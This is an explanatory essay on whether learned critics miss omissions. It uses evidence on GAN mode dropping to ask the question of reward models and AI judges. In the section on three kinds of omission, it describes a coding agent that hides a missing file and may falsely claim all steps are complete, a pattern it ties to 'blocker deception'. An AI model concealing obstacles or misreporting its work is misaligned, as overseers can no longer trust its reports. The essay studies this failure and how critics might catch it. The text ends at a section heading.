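# Do learned critics miss omissions? What GAN discriminators suggest about reward models and AI judges

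## What is a learned critic, and what counts as an omission?

A learned critic is a trained model whose score or verdict people use to train or check another model, called the policy. Developers use critics when nobody can write down a rule for good output. For example, no formula separates a realistic photograph of a face from an unrealistic one, or a helpful answer from a useless one, so developers train a model to tell them apart.

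One such critic, the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), has a well-documented weakness. Image generators trained against a discriminator often stop producing whole parts of the data they should imitate, and the discriminator does little to correct this. For example, a generator that should draw all ten handwritten digits may end up drawing only three, though it draws those convincingly. Language models now train against critics too, chiefly reward models and AI judges. The question is whether these critics also miss what an output leaves out, even when they catch what it gets wrong.

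### The discriminator

A GAN, a design that dates from 2014, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator plays the part of the policy. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The generator takes in random numbers (the noise) and turns them into a sample, say an image.
2. The discriminator takes in images, some from a collection of real photographs and some from the generator, and gives each a number between 0 and 1. The number estimates the probability that the image is real.
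3. An update to the discriminator raises its scores for real images and lowers them for generated ones.
4. An update to the generator changes its images so that the discriminator scores them higher.

*Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) gives the whole contest in one line, where x is a real image, z is the noise, G is the generator and D the discriminator:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

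E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over generated ones in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the total and the generator to decrease it. If the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.1, both terms are about −0.1, close to their maximum of zero. If it cannot tell the two apart and gives everything 0.5, both terms fall to about −0.7. Only the second term contains G. The generator never receives a real image, and it learns about the real collection only through the discriminator's scores.

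Training continues until the generator wins, meaning the discriminator can do no better than guess. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can win while its distribution (how often it produces each sort of image) is still far from the real one. The missing part tends to be a mode, a distinct cluster in the data such as one digit among the ten. This failure to produce some modes is called mode dropping. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, attribute it to a combination of causes, including the discriminator's limited size and the generator's training objective.

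### The reward model

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons between answers to give each answer a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used one to train OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with its last layer removed, so that it took a prompt and an answer and produced a single number.

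The link between rankings and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1. The difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that a person prefers a. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if they chose b, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights most.

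Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores count here, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it doesn't mean that the answer contains everything it should. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The comparisons are also limited, because if both answers in a pair leave out the same warning, the person's choice between them carries no information about that warning.

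Reward models are fairly good at predicting which response a labeler will prefer. The ones Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of labelers who hadn't contributed training data about 70% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The language model, or policy, is then trained against the reward model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from where it started. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and train a new reward model. In the InstructGPT work, though, most comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained against any reward model. A reward model may therefore be scoring a policy quite unlike the ones it learned from, whereas a GAN discriminator continually gets fresh samples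 from the generator.

### The AI judge

An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess another model's output, and it may need no special training. Lambert's textbook reproduces an early and influential set of instructions from a chat test called MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two assistants' answers to a user's question, consider their "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", give a brief explanation, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. It must not let the length of an answer influence its choice. The list of criteria doesn't include completeness, though depth and level of detail are close to it.

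Other judges compare a single output with the material it should reflect. Companies sell AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual automatic check is a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

Developers also use judges instead of human labelers to produce preference data, as Lambert's textbook describes. A judge's blind spots can then affect a policy's training as well as its evaluation.

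The critics differ in ways that matter for omissions.

| | GAN discriminator | Reward model | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data or other reference | Real samples, all through training | None when scoring; it learned from comparisons between answers | Only what someone puts in its instructions, such as a transcript or a list of criteria |
| Retraining as the policy changes | Constant | Possible between rounds of training | Usually none |
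| Outputs per score or verdict | One, in the basic design | One | One, or two side by side |
| Access to prompt or source | None in the basic design; conditional GANs supply a label or similar | The prompt, and a source document if the prompt contains it | Usually the prompt; the source if someone supplies it |

### Three kinds of omission

An omission is something missing that should be there. The opposite is a commission error, something present that is false or unwanted. The best-known commission error in language models is the hallucination, an untrue statement, and researchers have given it far more attention than omissions. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter reports that a quick search of papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, found 96 that mention hallucination and none that mention omission.

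Omissions seem to matter in practice, despite this neglect. Reiter cites a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues examined language models' recommendations in 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those responses were harmful because of what they left out.

"Omission" covers several quite different failures, however, and a critic could be good at catching one of them and hopeless at another.

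**A missing kind of answer** is an absence visible only across many outputs, and is the language model's version of mode dropping. If a story-writing model never writes a tragedy, each of its stories may still be excellent, and someone who reads just one has no grounds for complaint. To notice the gap, a reader would have to go through a few hundred stories and count the tragedies.

**Missing content** is a fact, caveat, case or step that should be in an output but isn't. For example, a patient tells the doctor about a penicillin allergy, and the note doesn't record it. A reader can detect this failure from a single note if they also have the transcript. Fox and colleagues report an audit that tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes produced, 31% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about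 allergies and medications.

**Non-disclosure** is a policy's failure to report something about its own work. For example, a coding agent updating a program finds that a file it needs is missing, works around the gap, and hands over the result without mentioning the missing file. A reader can't detect this from the transcript of the request, and may not be able to detect it from the finished code, so they would have to check the log of what the agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception"; "blocker" is a programmers' term for an obstacle that holds up work.

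Non-disclosure often occurs with a commission error. An agent that skips a step and doesn't mention it has left something out. If it also claims that every step is complete, it has stated a falsehood, which a critic may catch even if it can't detect non-disclosure.

All of these definitions depend on the word "should". Someone has to decide what a text should include, because a note that recorded every sentence of a consultation would be useless. Reiter observes that most generated texts summarise their input, so a checker needs enough knowledge of the field to know which content is essential to the text's purpose. A critic's reference is whatever it uses to determine what should be there, whether that is real data, a source document, a list of facts or a set of written criteria.

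Without written grading criteria, models do not agree very well about how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade how serious it would be to lose the same details. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.18. A different pair of models given written criteria reached 0.66, which is much better but still leaves room for disagreement about what a given note has omitted.

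### Precision and recall

Two measures distinguish errors from omissions. Precision is the share of a model's output that is good. Recall, or coverage, is the share of what the model should have produced that it did produce.

Suppose a consultation establishes ten facts that belong in the note. One scribe records six of them and adds two false statements, so its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60%. A more cautious scribe records three of the facts and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 30%. A critic that only checks whether each statement is true will prefer the second note, even though it omits seven of the ten facts.

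The same calculation applies to a whole distribution. A generator that draws flawless 1s, 7s and 9s and no other digit has perfect precision but covers only three of ten modes. Li and Malik describe how a small model can look excellent by using all its capacity on a few modes. A person can see at once that an image is blurred, but looking at samples won't show them which modes are missing, because they can't hold a large training set in memory to compare against.

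They trace people's trust in good-looking samples to older generative models, which were trained by maximum likelihood. This method maximizes the product of the probabilities that the model gives to all the training examples. A single probability near zero makes the whole product tiny, so the model could not ignore any example. With recall more or less guaranteed, precision was a fair measure of progress. GANs removed that guarantee, but researchers kept judging them by the quality of their samples.

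Many language models go through a similar change during training. They first learn to predict text by maximum likelihood, and are then trained against a reward model. The reward model's score for a good answer doesn't account for other answers the policy has stopped giving. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may preserve some of them.

### How much the GAN record can show

The failure of discriminators is a reason to look for the same failure in reward models and AI judges, but it doesn't establish that they miss omissions too. Some differences between the critics make that less likely, and others make it more likely. A judge with the transcript can check the note against it and find the missing allergy, and a basic GAN has no equivalent. The judge may also have learned in training that clinical notes normally list allergies. But a discriminator learns from real data and is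 constantly retrained, and generators still drop modes. A fixed reward model has neither advantage, so one might expect it to do worse at detecting missing kinds of answer.

The comparison also fits some omissions much better than others. Mode dropping is a failure across many outputs, like that of the story writer who never writes tragedies. The clinical note without the allergy is more like a portrait without a nose, which a discriminator would probably reject easily, since the real faces it trains on have noses. Fox and colleagues found AI judges far better at catching added or altered facts than absent ones. If AI judges do badly on missing content, the cause may have little to do with what goes wrong in a GAN. The comparison fits non-disclosure even less well, because a GAN's generator does no work that it could fail to report.

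## Why does a GAN discriminator let the generator drop modes?

Even a perfect discriminator would not prevent mode dropping. It would give high scores to images from the dropped modes, but a generator that never produces those images would never receive the scores. Real discriminators add further problems because they have limited size and train against a generator that keeps changing.

### What a perfect discriminator registers

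Let p(x) be how often an image x occurs in the real data, and g(x) how often the generator produces it. In the GAN objective, each image contributes

p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x))

The best score for an image is the one that makes this sum largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues derived this ideal discriminator in the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. The discriminator is trained to approximate it, though no real network attains it.

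Suppose half the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces only flawless cats. For cats, g is twice p, so the ideal score is 1/3. For dogs, g is zero, so the ideal score is 1. If the generator matched the data, every image would score 1/2. The scores therefore reflect the omission. Cats score lower because the generator makes too many of them, and dogs score higher because every dog is real.

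A divergence condenses such differences into one number. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖g) = sum over x of p(x) log(p(x)/g(x))

It is zero when the two distributions match. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + g)/2:

JS(p, g) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(g‖m)

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) recounts that, with the ideal discriminator, the GAN objective equals 2 JS(p, g) − 2 log 2. A generator trained against that discriminator would therefore minimise the JS divergence. In the example, m is 75% cats and 25% dogs, and the divergence is 0.216 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or 0.693, for distributions that don't overlap.

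The signal is much weaker when the missing mode is rare. If dogs make up only 1% of the real photographs and the generator drops them, the ideal score for cats is 0.99/1.99, or 0.4975, and the JS divergence is about 0.0035 nats. The ideal score for dogs is still 1, but a real network could easily fail to learn that cats should score 0.0025 below 0.5.

The larger difficulty is that the generator learns only from the scores of images it has just produced. The training algorithm works out how a small change to each image would change its score, then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. The score of 1 for dogs never enters this calculation, because the batch contains no dogs. Every cat scores 1/3, so turning one cat into a slightly different cat gains nothing. A real discriminator's scores might rise along some path from cats to dogs, but the objective doesn't require this.

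### No downhill route to the missing mode

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) formalized this argument in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*. If training could move probability directly from cats to dogs, every step toward the real proportions would lower the JS divergence. With real data split evenly between the two, the divergence would be 0.216 for a generator that made only cats and 0.102 for one that made 10% dogs. But training changes the images, and an image changing from a cat to a dog passes through stages that are neither.

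Their smallest case has two real images and two generated ones. If both generated images coincide with the same real image, the JS divergence is 0.216, as in the example with cats. If one of them moves away, the discriminator can identify it as a fake with certainty, and the divergence rises to 0.347. The divergence falls to zero only when that image lands exactly on the second real one. Every small step away from the covered image therefore makes the loss worse, so gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps, leaves both generated images where they are.

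Such traps are common. With n real images and n generated ones, there are nⁿ ways to place each generated image on a real one, and only n! of these arrangements cover every real image. Sun and colleagues proved that every other arrangement is a trap (a strict local minimum). For ten images, that means nearly ten billion traps and 3.6 million complete arrangements. The proof holds even when the discriminator can be any continuous function, so a bigger network wouldn't remove the traps.

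The theorem concerns the positions of a fixed, finite set of images, and it doesn't show how often training falls into a trap in practice. But Sun and colleagues did find the predicted trap in training runs on synthetic data.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation. The standard loss only requires the discriminator to separate real images from fake ones, and one boundary may be enough for that. The generator can then succeed by moving all its images just past that boundary, wherever it is. In the paper's test on a dataset with 1,000 modes, a stabilised GAN with the standard loss covered 693 of them, while one with a loss that compares each fake with a real image covered all 1,000.

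### What the loss penalises

The choice of divergence also matters, because KL is asymmetric. Forward KL, KL(p‖g), weights each image by how often it occurs in the real data. If the generator never produces dogs, forward KL is infinite because the formula divides by zero, even if dogs are only 1% of the data. Maximum likelihood training minimises forward KL.

Reverse KL, KL(g‖p), weights each image by how often the generator produces it, so dogs contribute nothing to the sum when the generator makes none. The omission shows up only indirectly, through the excess of cats, and adds 0.693 nats for the 50% mode and about 0.010 for the 1% mode. But if the generator produces anything that never occurs in the real data, reverse KL is infinite. Researchers call such a divergence mode-seeking, since a generator can keep it low by staying within a few modes.

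Dropping 1% of the data raises the JS divergence exactly as much as filling 1% of the output with rubbish. By this measure, the original GAN loss doesn't penalize omissions any less than rubbish, but training with it often fails completely.

Arjovsky and Bottou point out that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel patterns. A generator's images do too, since it usually starts from far fewer random numbers than an image has pixels. Two such sheets almost never line up, so some discriminator can separate real from fake perfectly, and its scores don't change near either sheet. The generator then gets almost no gradient. To test this, they froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders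 of magnitude even in the best case.

This result also qualifies the example with cats and dogs, which assumed flawless cats. If every generated cat has a detectable flaw, the JS divergence is at its maximum of 0.693 whether or not the generator also makes dogs. The discriminator can then classify every image correctly, while its scores for generated images carry no information about the missing dogs.

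To avoid vanishing gradients, GAN developers commonly use a different generator loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed. The generator minimises −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). This non-saturating loss gives a strong gradient when the discriminator is confident that an image is fake. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what it minimises when the discriminator is ideal and stays fixed during the generator's update:

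1. From the formula for D*, the ratio (1 − D*)/D* equals g/p. Reverse KL is the average of log(g/p) over generated images, so it equals the average of log(1 − D*) − log D*.
2. A change in the generator also changes the g inside the logarithm, but that effect averages to zero at the current settings. The gradient of KL(g‖p) is therefore the gradient of the average of log(1 − D*) plus that of the average of −log D*, with D* fixed in both.
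3. The average of log(1 − D*) is the original generator loss, and its gradient is that of 2 JS(p, g).
4. Subtracting it shows that the gradient of the non-saturating loss is the gradient of KL(g‖p) − 2 JS(p, g).

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, wrote out the definitions, collected terms and showed that the whole expression equals 2 KL(m‖p). This is a proper divergence, zero only when the generator matches the data. Arjovsky and Bottou had thought the minus sign looked like a fault because it seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues call the divergence softened reverse KL, and it is also mode-seeking.

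| Divergence, in nats | Generator drops a 50% mode | Generator drops a 1% mode | 1% of output is rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖g) | infinite | infinite | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL, KL(g‖p) | 0.693 | 0.010 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Non-saturating loss, 2 KL(m‖p) | 0.262 | 0.0031 | infinite |

As the columns show, the non-saturating loss penalises dropping a 50% mode slightly more than JS does, but it penalises rubbish without limit. So a generator that can't draw everything well does better by dropping dogs than by drawing them badly.

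The choice of divergence matters when the generator doesn't match the data exactly. All these divergences are zero at an exact match, so a flexible enough generator with ideal training would learn the same distribution under any of them. Shannon and colleagues demonstrated the difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with two overlapping humps, which it can't match. The original loss and the non-saturating loss settled on different curves, each close to the minimum of its own divergence.

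Researchers disagree about how much divergences explain about GAN training. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) argues that training can reach a good solution without reducing the JS divergence at every step. It shows that the non-saturating loss still gives a useful gradient for two widely separated bell curves, where the gradient of JS nearly vanishes. Shannon and colleagues reply that this gradient is that of softened reverse KL, so the example only counts against the claim that GANs minimise JS. That seems right, but their own evidence from a large model is mixed. In StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces trained with a modified non-saturating loss, the discriminator's scores showed no substantial mode-seeking.

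They also point out that the discriminator still trains on the original objective, which treats both kinds of error alike. The discriminator may therefore detect a dropped mode even though the generator's loss penalizes the omission only slightly.

### How the loss weights each sample

*Sample Weighting as an Explanation for Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Eide, Solberg and Kåsen, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without using divergences. For any single generated image, the original and non-saturating losses both push the generator towards a higher score, but with different strengths. Differentiating each loss with respect to the discriminator's raw output (before the sigmoid turns it into the probability D) gives a weight of D for the original loss and 1 − D for the non-saturating one.

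If the real data is split evenly between cats and dogs but the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs, the ideal score is 0.36 for cats and 0.83 for dogs. Each mode's share of the update depends on the weight of each image multiplied by how often it occurs. Under the original loss, cats have about four times the influence of dogs. Under the non-saturating loss, they have about 35 times the influence, because cats are both more numerous and more heavily weighted.

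The generator uses the same parameters for all images, so updates that improve cats can damage its ability to produce dogs. As dogs become rarer, they influence the updates even less. A generator that produced its first few dogs by chance would hardly learn from them, because their high scores would give them near-zero weight in the updates.

Eide and colleagues tested this by changing the weighting while keeping the overall size of the updates about the same. They trained simple networks on handwritten digits for 1,000 passes through the data. With the non-saturating loss, the networks produced only 1s (75%), 7s (15%) and 9s (10%). With the original weighting, they produced all ten digits, though 45% of the output was still 1s. The weighting still made a large difference when the researchers made the updates exactly equal in size. This is good evidence that weighting can cause mode dropping,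 at least in small networks. However, the non-saturating loss doesn't make collapse inevitable, because stopping early or adding regularisation mostly fixed the problem on the digits.

### When the discriminator is too small

So far we have mostly assumed an ideal discriminator, but a real one has a limited number of parameters. Arora and colleagues calculated how few distinct images a generator needs to fool it. They define the neural net distance between two distributions as how well the best discriminator of a given design can separate them, compared with guessing.

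Draw m real images at random, and imagine a generator that reproduces only those, with equal frequency. The theorem says that if the discriminator has N parameters, and

m ≥ c N Δ² log(L L′ N/ε) / ε²

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−N) the neural net distance between the generator's output and the full real distribution is at most ε. Here c is a fixed constant, and Δ, L and L′ describe how smooth the set-up is. The function applied to the scores must stay between −Δ and Δ and change at a rate of at most L′. The discriminator's output must change at a rate of at most L as its parameters change. A plain logarithm breaks the first condition, because it falls without limit near zero, but a slightly altered one satisfies it. Leaving the constants aside, about N log N/ε² images are enough.

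The proof has four steps:

1. Take one discriminator with fixed parameters. Its average result on m random real images is probably close to its average on all real images. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about averages, shows that the chance of a gap larger than ε/4 shrinks exponentially as m grows.
2. There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but those with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores. A finite grid of parameter settings can therefore stand in for all of them. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly N log(N/ε).
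3. Add up the chances of a large gap over the whole grid. Once m is large enough, the total is still tiny, so with high probability no discriminator on the grid has a large gap.
4. Every other discriminator is close to one on the grid, so it can't have a large gap either.

Therefore, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the m memorised images from the full distribution by more than ε. Training on more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from the number of distinct discriminators, and the proof holds for all of them at once.

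The theorem explains less about everyday mode dropping than it may seem to. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε of 0.1, the formula gives more than a billion images, even before the constants. A generator with that many different images would miss modes only if the data had a vast number of them. Arora and colleagues argue that it might, since the possible number of modes grows exponentially with dimension. But a billion handwritten digits drawn at random would include all ten, so the theorem can't explain why a generator would draw only 1s, 7s and 9s. Even a small discriminator could distinguish that generator's output from the real data. The theorem leaves open whether a much smaller set of images would also fool the discriminator.

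An unlimited discriminator has the opposite fault, because it would reject even a perfect generator. Arora and colleagues show that the JS divergence between two finite samples from the same bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions is at its maximum. The samples share no points, so an unlimited discriminator can memorise which point came from which sample.

*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) proposes a way to prevent mode dropping. The discriminator only has to distinguish the real data from what this particular kind of generator can produce, rather than distinguish every possible pair of distributions. The paper compares the neural net distance with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If the modes are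 far apart, a generator can't drop many of them and keep the Wasserstein distance small.

Bai and colleagues say that a discriminator family has "restricted approximability" if, for every generator in a chosen class, its neural net distance is small only when the Wasserstein distance is also small. They construct such families, and for one class of generators, a discriminator slightly deeper than the generator is enough. This class includes generators with exponentially many modes, and a small neural net distance guarantees that most of the modes appear in the output. A discriminator of moderate size can therefore detect missing modes, although the work of Arora and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

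The guarantee requires a good deal, however:

- The main results assume that some generator in the class could produce the real data exactly.
- The generator must be invertible, so that one can recover the noise from the image, or at least injective, so that different noise never gives the same image. Without some such restriction, a generator could produce output that looks random to any discriminator running in a reasonable time.
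- The discriminator's design must suit the generator's. In the invertible case, it has to be able to compute the logarithm of the ratio between two generators' probabilities.
- Training must actually reach a small neural net distance, and Bai and colleagues leave open how to do that efficiently.

They think an invertible network probably can't generate real image data, which would rule out the simplest neural-network case for images. The injective case is more realistic, but it needs a specially constructed discriminator. But in experiments with points on a circle and a spiral, ordinary small networks also worked. The neural net distance rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance, and the generators learned both shapes well.

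Bai and colleagues conjecture that GANs lose diversity because training doesn't find the best solution, rather than because discriminators are too weak. They note that a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's output from real data. If so, the generator hasn't won in the sense that Arora and colleagues' theorem describes. The experiment in which a new discriminator reached 100% accuracy also suggests this. But in both cases, the discriminator may have relied on small flaws in the images rather than detecting missing modes.

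### Forgetting and circling

Training can also go wrong because the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. Each step trains it on real images and the generator's current output, but not on the generator's earlier output. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) treats this as a sequence of different tasks, in which learning each new task overwrites the knowledge needed for earlier ones.

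In one experiment, a small GAN was trained on points in eight clusters around a circle. The generator's points bunched together in one region, and the discriminator learned to give higher scores to points further from them, whether or not any real data was there. The generated points therefore all moved in much the same direction instead of spreading out over the eight clusters. After they moved, the discriminator lowered its scores in the new region and lost what it had learned about the old one. At step 3,500, it classified the points generated at step 3,000 as real. As this process repeated, the generated points kept moving around the circle indefinitely.

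Mode dropping and forgetting made each other worse in this experiment. The discriminator can easily separate a tight cluster of fakes from distant real data without learning what that data looks like, so it can't guide the generator toward it.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) independently describes the same process and observes that a collapsed generator can return to modes it dropped earlier. A mode that is missing when training stops may have been present before. Thanh-Tung and Tran found similar instability with handwritten digits and small colour photographs. A convolutional network trained on faces forgot much less, so the severity of forgetting depends on the network and the data.

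A discriminator has to be retrained constantly to keep up with the generator. This looks like an advantage over fixed reward models, but retraining can also erase what the discriminator learned earlier.

### Separate causes

One cause of dropped modes is that the generator gets no scores from places where it produces nothing, and gradient descent may be unable to move its images there. A second is that the usual loss penalises a missing mode lightly compared with a fake. The calculations behind both causes assume an ideal discriminator, so neither depends on a flaw in it. A third cause is a discriminator too weak to tell thin coverage from full coverage. In that case the discriminator does fail to detect the omission. The fourth is unstable training, in which the discriminator loses what it had learned or never learns it. A generator's missing modes therefore don't prove that its discriminator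 couldn't recognise them, since the discriminator may score every missing image correctly while the generator learns nothing from those scores.

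## How much did trained GANs leave out, and which tests showed it?

Trained GANs left out a lot, including common things such as people in front of churches. These omissions are hard to spot by looking through samples, so researchers devised tests that count things across thousands of images or compare generated images with real ones. A GAN can pass one of these tests and fail another because they measure different things.

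### Counting duplicates

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Repeats become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this "birthday paradox" to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce:

1. Generate a batch of M images.
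2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates. They needn't match pixel for pixel, as long as a person would call them the same image.
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which at least half the batches contain a duplicate.

Suppose that N images account for a share ρ of everything the generator produces. Arora and Zhang give this lower bound on the chance of a duplicate:

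P(duplicate) ≥ 1 − exp(−M²ρ / (2N))

The ρ should be squared, because both images in a duplicate pair must come from the N images, but this hardly matters when ρ is close to 1. If ρ is 1 and N is about 115,000, half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang use the simpler estimate M², which gives 160,000.

Arora and Zhang applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 were enough to find duplicates, which implies about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the number of photographs in the training set. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, whose discriminator judges each image together with its noise, needed batches of about 1,000, which implies about a million different faces. That is five times the size of the training set, but they argue that it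 is still tiny compared with the number of possible combinations of features, hair, expression, pose and lighting.

The duplicated faces differed from their nearest matches in the training data, so the duplicates came from the generators' lack of variety and not simply from memorised photographs.

Some results were much worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures with 6,000 in each of ten classes, Arora and Zhang tested what was then the best generator for that dataset. It took batches of 500 generated images to find duplicate aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships, but batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs. By the formula above, a batch size of 50 implies that the generator could produce fewer than 2,000 different cars.

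Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with increasingly large discriminators, keeping everything else the same. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. This fits the capacity theorem of Arora, Ge and colleagues, in which the number of images needed to fool a discriminator grows in proportion to its size. But this was one crude experiment, as Arora and Zhang acknowledge, and a larger discriminator may also improve training in other ways.

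The birthday test's main weakness is that it ignores what the images show. A generator that drew a billion different cats and no dogs would pass easily. A GAN with a huge range can also fail the test if it produces a few images too often. If one image made up 10% of the output and no other ever repeated, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 60% of the time. Arora and Zhang reasonably count such lopsided output as a failure too, but it is a different problem from having a small range.

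The test also needs sharp images. When Arora and Zhang tried it on a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Among the remaining images, even the closest pairs didn't look alike.

### Counting objects

To find what was missing, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the area that each class of object covered in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images of scenes (*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*). They measured this with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 classes such as "bed", "person" or "fence".

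The generators produced too little of many ordinary things:

- **Churches:** a model called Progressive GAN produced too few people, cars and fences.
- **Bedrooms:** Progressive GAN left out many people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. An older model, WGAN-GP, didn't even produce enough beds. The newer StyleGAN matched the real proportions of beds and curtains, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.
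- **Other rooms:** Progressive GAN's kitchens had too few chairs and stove exhausts, and its living rooms lacked coffee tables and ottomans.

Bau and colleagues condensed the differences into a score called the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

‖μg − μt‖² + Tr(Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½)

Here μ is the list of average pixel counts for each class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the counts vary, both individually and together. The letters g and t stand for generated and real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. On bedrooms, WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other, so StyleGAN was much closer to the real data than the other two models, but the remaining difference was still well beyond sampling error.

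These figures don't show whether the generator leaves people out or draws them too badly for the segmentation network to detect. To investigate, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained people or other under-represented objects and searched for the closest image the generator could make.

Existing methods couldn't reliably find the noise that produces a given image in Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, even when the generator itself had made the image. So Bau and colleagues searched for an input to the later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly others, so if they can't produce an image, neither can the whole generator. The method reconstructed the generator's own images with more than 99% accuracy, which suggests that its failures on real photographs came mostly from the generator's limits and not from the search. The search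 might still do worse on photographs, because the network that supplied its starting points was trained on generated images.

Large human figures disappeared from the reconstructions rather than appearing blurred or distorted, and the scenes looked plausible without them. The omission is hard to detect for any critic that looks at one image at a time, because the image has no visible flaw. The missing person is obvious when the reconstruction is compared with the original photograph.

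Rarity doesn't fully explain what the generators left out. In the church photographs, people are more common than fountains, but the generator left out people more. Bau and colleagues suggest that GANs leave out things that are hard to draw. The non-saturating loss would be expected to produce similar behaviour, because it penalises a bad drawing much more than a missing one. But Progressive GAN's usual loss is based on the Wasserstein distance, so that asymmetry can't be the whole explanation.

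Object counts also miss some omissions. A segmentation network can count only the classes it was trained to recognize, and its totals don't show whether styles or unusual arrangements are missing. Bau and colleagues found that the church generator also dropped some architectural styles, but they found this by looking at reconstructions rather than from the counts.

### Counting known modes

Modes are easier to count when researchers build a dataset whose modes they know in advance. The usual one is Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three random handwritten digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels. This gives 1,000 possible combinations, from 000 to 999, all about equally common. After training a GAN on these images, researchers use a digit classifier to read each channel of its output and count how many combinations appear. They often also calculate the KL divergence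 between the generated and real frequencies, since a generator could make all 1,000 combinations but make some far too rarely.

Huang and colleagues used this test to compare loss functions. Their GAN with the standard loss missed 307 modes. Those modes were as common in the training data as the others, so rarity can't explain why the GAN missed them.

Even a perfect generator would miss about seven of the 1,000 modes in a sample of 5,000 by chance. The classifier can cause the opposite error. It has to assign a digit to every channel, even a meaningless smudge, so a few smudges might count as newly covered modes. A generator that always drew the same 7 would also get full credit for 7s.

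### Precision and recall for images

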